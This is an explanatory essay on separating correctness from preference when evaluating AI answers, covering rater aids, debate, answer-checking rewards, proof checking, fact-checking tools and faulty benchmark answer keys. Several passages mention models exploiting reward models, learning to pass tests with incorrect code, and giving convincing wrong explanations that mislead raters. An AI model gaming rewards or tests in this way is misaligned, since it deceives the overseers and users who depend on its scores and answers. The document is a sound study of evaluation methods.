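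There was no answer key, so these figures don't measure accuracy, and deciding whether a speech is emotive differs from deciding whether a dose is right. But when the researchers rewrote one vague set of instructions with clearer definitions and rules for mixed cases, the coders' agreement on that task rose from about 0.27 to 0.64. A developer whose raters disagree about what counts as a factual error may gain more from rewriting the guidelines than from hiring more raters.

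Models, coders and crowdworkers also tended to disagree on the same texts. Disagreement is therefore a useful sign that a text needs a closer look, but combining votes from people and models has limited benefit because the same texts are hard for both.

### When the assistant explains its verdict

An AI assistant could help lay raters by doing the checking that takes them too long. Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* by having 80 crowdworkers judge 20 claims each. Half of the claims were true, and all were written to fool people. Some participants saw only the claim. Others also saw ten paragraphs from Wikipedia, an explanation by ChatGPT (then GPT-3.5) based on those paragraphs, or both.

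Participants without help were right 59% of the time. The paragraphs raised this to 73% and the explanation to 74%, and people with the explanation needed one minute per claim instead of two and a half. These averages combine very different results for the claims ChatGPT got right and those it got wrong.

| What participants saw | Accuracy when ChatGPT's explanation was right | Accuracy when it was wrong |
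|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Wikipedia paragraphs | 79% | 54% |
| ChatGPT's explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Paragraphs and explanation | 87% | 43% |
| ChatGPT's arguments for both sides | 73% | 56% |

People did worse with a wrong explanation than with no help. Participants said the explanations looked convincing, especially with quotations, or that they trusted ChatGPT because they knew nothing about the subject. They spent about as long on the wrong explanations as on the right ones. Those who caught an error most often noticed that the explanation contradicted itself.

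On these figures, participants were 8 points more accurate with an explanation than with the paragraphs when the explanation was right, and 19 points less accurate when it was wrong. Explanations are therefore the better form of help only if the assistant is right more than about 70% of the time. ChatGPT was right on 78% of the claims, and a stronger assistant would do better on average. But a participant who copied ChatGPT's verdict would have been right 78% of the time, slightly more often than the people who read its explanation and decided for themselves.

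Voting can't correct for a wrong explanation that every rater sees. If 11 raters each have a 35% chance of being right when the explanation is wrong, their majority is right only 15% of the time, even if their errors are otherwise independent.

Showing people arguments for both sides made them less likely to be misled by wrong explanations, but it lowered their accuracy by 14 points on claims where the single explanation was right. ChatGPT could argue well for a false claim, as when it supported one about the baseball manager Joe Torre by inventing his place in the all-time rankings. Some participants believed it.

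### Critiques and debates

An AI assistant can save raters some searching by pointing out possible faults for them to check, rather than giving a verdict. OpenAI's CriticGPT (2024) did this for code. According to Jain and colleagues, it outperformed individual people, but people working with it did no better than CriticGPT alone. An assistant that finds more real faults also tends to invent more, which wastes the rater's time and may persuade the rater to reject a correct answer.

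In 2018, Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed debate, in which two copies of a model argue for different answers and a person decides between them. They hoped that lies would be harder to defend than to expose. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) describes the results of earlier experiments as mixed. Debate helped judges when the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't, but otherwise it did not reliably work better than letting the judge answer directly.

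In the researchers' own experiments, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated little-known scientific and technological developments in three short turns each. One question was whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial supersonic flight or a test flight. The researchers arranged for about half the judges to start with a false belief about the general topic.

| Form of help | Right before | Right after |
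|---|---|---|
| Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| One adviser, assigned the right or the wrong answer | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Majority vote of judges who had read a debate | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| Vote weighted by the judges' confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

The improvement from debate was statistically significant, and the single adviser produced no improvement. But the debate judges had started below the 50% expected from guessing. Their percentages correspond to 38 correct judges out of 92 before the debate and 53 after, and guessing could easily produce 53. With so few judges, the gap between debate and the single adviser afterwards could also be due to chance. The experiment is stronger evidence that debate moves people away from false beliefs than that it makes them reliable.

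Across the debate experiments, voting raised accuracy after reading only slightly, from 61.3% for individual judges to 62.5% for groups. Another set of judges discussed the question in small groups for three to ten minutes after reading, and their accuracy stayed at about 62–63%. Selecting judgements by the judges' own confidence helped more. Judgements with a confidence rating of 85 or more out of 100 were right 75% of the time, but they made up only 28% of the total.

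Carro and colleagues also had panels of seven AI judges deliberate. Panels made up of copies of one model, Claude Sonnet 4, got slightly worse (50.9% to 48.1%), though that change could be chance. Panels drawn from different models improved from 58.3% to 64.3%, apparently because judges with different weaknesses can correct each other more than copies can.

### Evidence without a verdict

Raters of AI answers have usually read the answer before they get any help. *Confirmation bias* (2025) concludes that it is hard to give meaningful help to people who have already seen the output of a system they know is usually right. One response is to withhold the assistant's opinion. Jain and colleagues built an assistant that searched the web, quoted sources, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict, and they tested nine ways of showing its work to raters. They focused on the 280 sentences where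 the assistant was least sure. Its verdicts on those sentences were right 60.5% of the time, less often than the crowdworkers' majority.

Unaided raters were right 69.3% of the time on these sentences. They reached 73.3% when shown only the search results and selected quotations, the only display that gave a statistically significant improvement. The quotations raised accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% when the assistant's hidden verdict was right, and when it was wrong, raters did about as well as without help (64.0% compared with 61.5%). Adding the assistant's reasoning and verdict raised accuracy to about 85% when the verdict was right, but made raters significantly less accurate than unaided ones when it was wrong. Si and colleagues had found the same pattern with a much weaker model. A display that argued both sides, like a short debate, made no clear difference in either case, perhaps because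 it was so long that raters ignored it.

The researchers then accepted the assistant's verdict where it was confident and used the majority verdict of human raters on the 280 sentences where it was not. This combination was right on 89.3% of all sentences with unaided raters and 91.3% with raters who saw the quotations, compared with 87.7% for the assistant alone. The researchers chose the cutoff for "confident" on the same sentences they used to measure the result, so the gain might be smaller on new sentences. Some of the raters who saw the quotations had also practiced in earlier rounds, which may account for part of their two-point advantage over unaided raters.

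Raters became more accurate with practice. In a later round with the same pool of people, unaided individual accuracy on the full set rose from 75.1% to 82.7%. The quotations no longer helped these more experienced raters on the doubtful sentences, and showing them the assistant's full reasoning, verdict and confidence made them less accurate than they were with no assistance.

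## Measuring correctness apart from preference

Quotations help raters, but raters must still decide whether a claim is true. The alternative is to check correctness by other means and ask people only which answer is clearer or more useful, much as patients in the CAHPS surveys report only what they observed.

### Matching a final answer

The simplest check works for questions with one short answer, such as a number. The developer stores the correct answer, the model writes its own in a specified place, and a program compares the two and gives a score of 1 or 0. Many scoring errors come from formatting. A crude program may reject 0.5 when the stored answer is 1/2, or find nothing to compare because the model left out the last line, where its answer belonged, as happened with the chatbot that scored 2.3% on GPQA Diamond.

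Developers had long used such scores to test models. The turning point in training came with *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), in which the Chinese company DeepSeek published a method that relied on them. For an experimental version, R1-Zero, DeepSeek used no preference ratings. It rewarded the model for right answers to problems with checkable results, and for laying out its work in a set format. The model wrote a group of answers to each problem, and the training program compared each answer's reward with the rest of the group:

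advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

If answers are scored only for correctness, with 1 for right and 0 for wrong, and 4 of 16 are right, the mean score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives each right answer +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58, and training makes the right ones more likely. If all 16 are right, or all are wrong, the model learns nothing from that problem. R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024, a set of problems from an American school competition, rose from 15.6% to 71.0%.

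DeepSeek avoided reward models for this work because it expected the model to learn to exploit them. But R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and switched between languages, problems that checking the final answer can't detect. For the finished R1, the company added written examples and, on general questions, reward models trained on preferences. In effect, it used automatic checks for correctness and preference ratings for matters of taste. It used these reward models only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps of the final training stage, because longer use led the model to exploit them.

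### Right answers reached by faulty steps

A right answer can come from wrong reasoning. In *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied a small model trained only on whether its final answers matched the reference answers. Four annotators reviewed its solutions and sorted the faulty ones that ended in the right answer.

| Fault | Example | Cases |
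|---|---|---|
| Ignored condition | divides by x without checking that x isn't zero; x turns out to be 2 | 34 |
| Numerical coincidence | cancels the 6s in 16/64 and gets 1/4 | 22 |
| Rule from a few cases | tries n = 1, 2 and 3 and concludes that n² + n is always even | 21 |
| "Miracle step" | confused working, then the correct x = 1003 with no reason given | 21 |
| Unproven assumption | assumes that the largest triangle is equilateral, which it is | 18 |
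| Harmless error | finds x = −5 instead of 5, but the question asks for the absolute value | 15 |

The miracle steps may come from memory. When the researchers made the model answer without any working, the right answer was among its 64 most likely guesses for 83% of the problems whose solutions had miracle steps, compared with 63% of those whose solutions had other faults. Some right answers could appear among 64 guesses without being memorized, but the difference is what one would expect if the model had seen some of the answers before.

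Larger models also reach right answers through faulty reasoning. Mang and colleagues picked 32 questions on which every right answer from the small model had faulty reasoning. GPT-5 got 29 of them right, but 4 of those answers had faulty reasoning. o4-mini, an older OpenAI model, got 25 right, 12 of them with faulty reasoning. These questions were chosen because they invite faulty reasoning, so the rates on ordinary questions are probably lower.

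A solution that reaches the right answer through faulty reasoning still serves someone who only needs the answer, but a student who copies it may learn an invalid method, such as cancelling the sixes in 16/64 to get 1/4. If training rewards only the final answer, this solution gets the same reward as a sound one, so the reward doesn't favor sound reasoning.

Mang and colleagues therefore trained the model with a reward that graded each solution's steps against a scoring guide for that problem. They gave it 1,024 attempts at each AIME 2024 problem and measured the share of problems for which it produced at least one right answer with sound reasoning. That share rose from 26.7% to 62.6%, and miracle steps became 71% less common. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so the size of the gain is uncertain. The model still reached the right answer only through unsound reasoning on another 21% of problems.

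### Running tests on code

For code, the developer runs the model's program on prepared inputs and usually counts it as correct only if it passes every test. In SWE-bench, a widely used benchmark, the model receives a real software project and a bug report. It edits the code, and the project's own tests then show whether the bug is fixed and everything else still works.

Incorrect programs can pass when there are too few tests. A program that fails on 1% of inputs has about a 71% chance of passing 34 randomly chosen tests, the average number in Wen and colleagues' experiment. Tests can also reject correct programs, for instance by requiring a function name that the task never mentioned. In training, accepting incorrect programs teaches a model to write code that passes the tests but may not be correct, while rejecting correct programs penalizes it for work that a user would have accepted.

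### Proofs that a computer can check

Mathematicians can write a theorem and its proof in Lean, a programming language in which a small trusted program checks every step. If Lean accepts a complete proof, the theorem follows from the axioms. This gives more certainty than any panel of experts can, but only about the theorem as written in Lean.

Translating a theorem into Lean can change its meaning. In *Turing Agent*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) had AI agents translate 143 statements from theoretical computer science. Lean accepted nearly all the translations as well-formed, but only about 57–62% had the same meaning as the original. Someone who knows the subject has to compare the Lean statement and its definitions with the original, although this takes far less time than checking a long proof.

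The written proof can also be wrong when the Lean proof is right. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen show this with a school-level example in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026). The theorem is that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. They gave ChatGPT a false proof, which factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)². At x = 0 that product is −1, while the original expression is 1. They asked for the same argument in Lean, but ChatGPT returned a valid proof with the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), which Lean accepted. A user who saw only that result might think the original argument had passed.

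Bastounis and colleagues found the same kind of mismatch in OpenAI's September 2026 proof about the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids. In one place, the paper states a stronger bound than the corresponding Lean code proves. The researchers don't claim that the paper is wrong. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026), Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. The mismatch matters to someone who wants to learn from the paper or build on one of its steps, but hardly matters to someone who only wants to know whether the theorem is true.

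### The 722 manuscripts

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model. *What the Machine Invented* (Xie, 2026) counts 372 families of related problems among them. Few people could judge any one of these papers, and nobody could judge them all. Earlier that year, OpenAI had written in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that the correctness of research-level proofs is hard to establish without expert review.

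In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), the mathematician Melissa Lee quotes a senior colleague who found a paper on one of his favorite problems so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away. His reaction is a fair expert preference rating, but it doesn't show whether the theorem is true, because an unreadable proof can still pass in Lean and good writing doesn't rule out a sign error.

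Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error, found within a day, invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others depended on. OpenAI also revised 14 more, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*. The 17 withdrawn or revised manuscripts make up 2.4% of the collection, but this figure includes only problems found early and is not an estimate of the error rate.

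By late November, about 42% of the main results had a Lean version, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expected most of the results to be right or fixable and some to have errors, possibly serious. He was most concerned about the results without a Lean check. He also wanted OpenAI to publish the problems its model had failed to solve. OpenAI had posed about 4,000 problems, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, so even if every published result were correct, that would not show how often the model's proofs are right.

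The collection includes 121 problems in theoretical computer science, 22 of which had no full Lean verification. Another group, Chen and colleagues, has since completed the verification for three of those 22, one of which required about a hundred intermediate results.

### Searching a proof for errors

Where there is no Lean proof, a language model can look for mistakes. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (Nie, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes a system, OSVerify, in which one model goes through the proof in pieces and lists everything that might be wrong. Another then decides whether each suspected error is real and serious enough to break the proof. The same model was much better at judging a specific suspected error than a whole proof, with an AUC of 0.90 compared with 0.68, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

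OSVerify is a filter for human experts. If p is the share of proofs that are valid, r the share of invalid proofs it rejects, and f the share of valid proofs it rejects by mistake, the number of proofs an expert must read for each valid one is

1 + (1 − p)(1 − r) / (p(1 − f))

If 5% of proofs are valid, the expert reads 20 for each valid one without a filter. On research-level problems, with f held to 5%, repeated votes by a single model rejected 36% of invalid proofs, which would reduce the 20 to about 14. The best version of OSVerify rejected 62%, which would reduce it to between 8 and 9. Nie and colleagues deliberately used fairly weak models, so stronger ones may do better.

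They also ran OSVerify on 11 OpenAI preprints and report that it found mistakes in all of them. According to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026), experts confirmed the mistakes, and the main conclusions survived revision. A score of 1 or 0 doesn't fit these papers well, because each had a faulty proof of a claim that still held once the proof was repaired.

The *Notes* also describe a manuscript that had passed three AI reviews after an earlier repair. OSVerify then found an error that broke the proof. Repeated approval from similar models can therefore be as weak a sign of correctness as repeated approval from raters who all judge by appearance.

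Even a correct proof may leave mathematicians dissatisfied. Vedomosti's *FT* (2026), a summary of a Financial Times report, quotes the number theorist Dongryul Kim on an OpenAI proof that bears directly on his work. He was glad to have the problem solved but didn't know whether anyone understood the proof. Mathematicians can report very well on their understanding of a proof, which Lean can't measure.

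### Checking facts one claim at a time

Most questions people ask chatbots have no answer key or formal proof. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2024), mostly at Google DeepMind, introduced SAFE for such questions in *Long-form factuality in large language models*. In SAFE, a language model splits an answer into single facts and rewrites each to make sense on its own, for example by replacing "he" with a name. It drops facts irrelevant to the question, then runs several Google searches for each remaining fact and decides whether the results support it.

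The researchers compared SAFE with crowdworkers' earlier labels for about 16,000 facts. The two agreed on 72%. The researchers examined 100 of the disagreements themselves and judged SAFE right in 76 and the crowdworkers right in 19. If that sample is typical, SAFE was about 16 percentage points more accurate than the crowdworkers overall (28% × 0.57), regardless of how often the two were right when they agreed. SAFE also cost about 19 cents per answer, compared with $4 for the crowdworkers.

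Part of this advantage may come from the sources, since the crowdworkers had worked from Wikipedia while SAFE and the researchers could use the wider web. The comparison also doesn't show how SAFE compares with specialists. It is still a strong result for 2024, because the crowdworkers were checking facts one at a time, which makes errors much easier to catch than a preference vote does.

SAFE's score also takes account of how much an answer tells the reader. It combines precision, the share of an answer's facts that the search supports, with recall, the number of supported facts divided by K, the number a reader would want (with a maximum of 1):

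score = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose one answer gives 10 facts, all supported, and another gives 64, of which 56 are supported. If K, the number of facts a reader wants, is set at 64, the short answer scores 0.27 and the long one 0.88. If K is set at 10, the short answer scores 1 and the long one 0.93. The ranking therefore depends on the choice of K, which is a matter of preference and can't be settled by searching for evidence.

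Newer checkers, such as the one used for Arena's factuality ranking, add better search and corrected probabilities. Arena found that accuracy was lowest on legal and government questions. It justifies automatic checking partly by saying that models are increasingly better than people at checking facts.

### When a model judge raises a false alarm

A checker that often rejects true claims would penalize good answers. In *Eval-Pair Matrix* (July 2026), Selvam and Ghosh tested how well three current models notice planted errors. They took questions with source passages and changed one claim in the passages. In one case, a 48% rise in attendance at women's basketball games became a 35% rise. The three models wrote answers from the altered passages, then judged every answer against the original passages without knowing what had changed.

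The judges missed between 9% and 22% of the planted errors that made it into answers, depending on the judge and on which model wrote the answer. They missed about a third when an answer gave both the true and the false value. They were no more lenient toward errors in their own model's answers, as the difference was half a percentage point and could easily be chance.

The judges also flagged some answers labeled as avoiding the planted error. People reviewed 25 of these apparent false alarms and found no genuine ones. In some, the judge had found a different, real error. In others, the answer did contain the planted error and the label was wrong. Some cases were unclear. An automatic comparison with the labels would have counted all 25 as mistakes by the judges.

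Model judges may still raise false alarms. The 25 were chosen to cover particular kinds of answer, so they can't be used to estimate how often this happens. Even in a random sample of 25, finding no false alarms would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 11%. The judges were also given the relevant passages, whereas a checker on the open web has to find its sources. And an answer can agree with its passages and still be false, as some of WebGPT's answers did.

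### Scoring guides written by experts

Some answers are too complex for a single fact-check. A medical answer may contain no false statement and still leave out the advice that matters most. For such answers, an expert can write a guide in advance that lists what a good answer should and should not do and assigns points to each item. A person or a model then marks each item as met or not.

In HealthBench, OpenAI's medical test, items carry between −10 and 10 points. The score is the points earned divided by the total of all the positive points. An invented guide for a question about a baby with a fever might look like this:

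| Item | Points |
|---|---|
| Says that a baby under three months with a fever needs medical care at once | +10 |
| Asks for the baby's age and temperature | +5 |
| Uses words a parent would understand | +3 |
| Recommends aspirin | −10 |

An answer that meets the first and third items in the marking guide earns 13 of 18 points, or 72%. If it also recommends aspirin, which can be dangerous for children, its score falls to 17%. A rater choosing between two friendly answers could easily miss the aspirin. Graders using the guide have to check for it, but they don't need to know why it is dangerous, because a physician wrote the guide.

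Splitting the judgement this way also shows where an answer lost points. But some items still call for judgement, and physicians disagreed on more than a fifth of cases in HealthBench. A guide also omits whatever its writer didn't foresee, so this one deducts nothing if the answer invents a drug. Scoring guides contain preferences too, because the expert who writes one decides how much plain language matters compared with safety, though those preferences are written down where others can dispute them.

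### People write the answer keys

The main objection to all these methods is that their answer keys still depend on human judgement. People write the problems, tests and scoring guides, and label the claims that Arena uses to correct its checker's probabilities. If those people are wrong, every score based on their work is wrong in the same direction.

Such errors are common even in prestigious tests. FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems from Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress. In June 2026, Epoch published a corrected version that addressed errors in 42% of all the problems (*FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, 2026). The hardest tier went from 50 problems to 43. Professional mathematicians had written these problems, and the test had been in use for about a year and a half.

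OpenAI found similar problems in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks that human reviewers had already screened. As The Decoder reported in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*, the company audited 138 tasks that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% had tests that reject correct solutions. These tasks, about 82 in total, make up 16% of the whole set, so a programmer who made no mistakes could lose a substantial number of points. In 2026 OpenAI also audited SWE-bench Pro, a newer and harder set.

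Defenders of separate measurement can reply that errors in an answer key can be found and fixed once. When Epoch corrects an answer, it can regrade every stored solution with very little work and grade all later models against the corrected key. A voter's mistake can't be fixed this way, because the next visitor types a new question and may make the same mistake again. Strong models also help to find errors in the key, because an answer is worth rechecking when several models independently agree on a different one.

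Careful labelling is also practical on a small scale. At ten minutes a claim, experts would need about 830 hours to label 5,000 claims for correcting a checker. Labelling the two million claims in Arena's audit at that rate would take more than 330,000 hours.

This reply is largely right, but auditors find only the kinds of error they look for. OpenAI examined tasks that models often failed, where tests that reject good code are likely to be found. Tests that accept bad code are more likely to be among the tasks that models pass. Correction also comes too late for a model that has already trained on the faulty key. Some faults can't be corrected at all and require new problems, as when OpenAI's audit found that leading models had seen some of the SWE-bench problems during training.

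### Questions that no instrument covers

In almost a quarter of the battles in Arena's text arena, neither answer contained a claim that software could check on the web. Some users in those battles wanted a poem or a joke, where there is nothing to verify. Others may have asked whether to take a job or how to word an apology. Answers to those questions may rest on facts, but their quality depends mostly on what the user values, and the user is the right judge of that.

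Other questions have a true answer that none of these methods can establish. A forecast can't be scored until the event happens. Only the owner of a noisy boiler can observe it, so the best available evidence that advice about it was right is the owner's report the next day that the noise stopped. Historians who have read all the sources may still disagree about why a war began, and if a checker gives one explanation a probability of 0.7, that score mostly reflects which view is more common online.

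Sometimes people can't check an answer because they don't have access to it. In October 2026, OpenAI announced a proof concerning Yang-Mills theory, part of the mathematics behind particle physics, but kept its 1,147 pages private while five physicists decided what to do with them. Hindustan Times reports that mathematicians outside that group can't tell how seriously to take the proof until they can read it.

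### Putting separate scores together

A developer who measures preference and correctness separately may still have to choose one model. Suppose model A scores 80 out of 100 for preference and 60 for accuracy, and model B scores 60 for preference and 90 for accuracy.

| Rule | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| 75% preference, 25% accuracy | 75 | 67.5 |
| equal weights | 70 | 75 |
| preference × accuracy, divided by 100 | 48 | 54 |
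| at least 80 for accuracy, then rank by preference | excluded | 60 |

With a weighted average, the kind of rule behind Arena's composite score, B overtakes A once accuracy counts for more than 40%. Below that weight, a high enough score for appeal can make up for any number of errors. A minimum standard comes closer to Brackstone's view that nothing else makes up for poor accuracy. Its weakness is the cutoff, since a model that scores 79.9 for accuracy is excluded while one that scores 80.1 isn't penalized.

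In training, a developer can likewise add the rewards for correctness and preference together, but a sufficiently likeable wrong answer may then still score higher than a right one. Alternatively, the developer can give the lowest reward to every answer that fails the correctness check and use preferences only to choose among those that pass. This second method avoids rewarding convincing errors that the check catches, but it can still reward those the check misses, and further training on preferences may make them more common.

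The minimum acceptable accuracy also depends on the use. A hospital choosing a chatbot for questions about drug doses might require 99% accuracy and ignore charm, while a novelist looking for plot ideas might not care about accuracy. Both can find what they need if the two scores are published separately, but not if they are combined into a single number.
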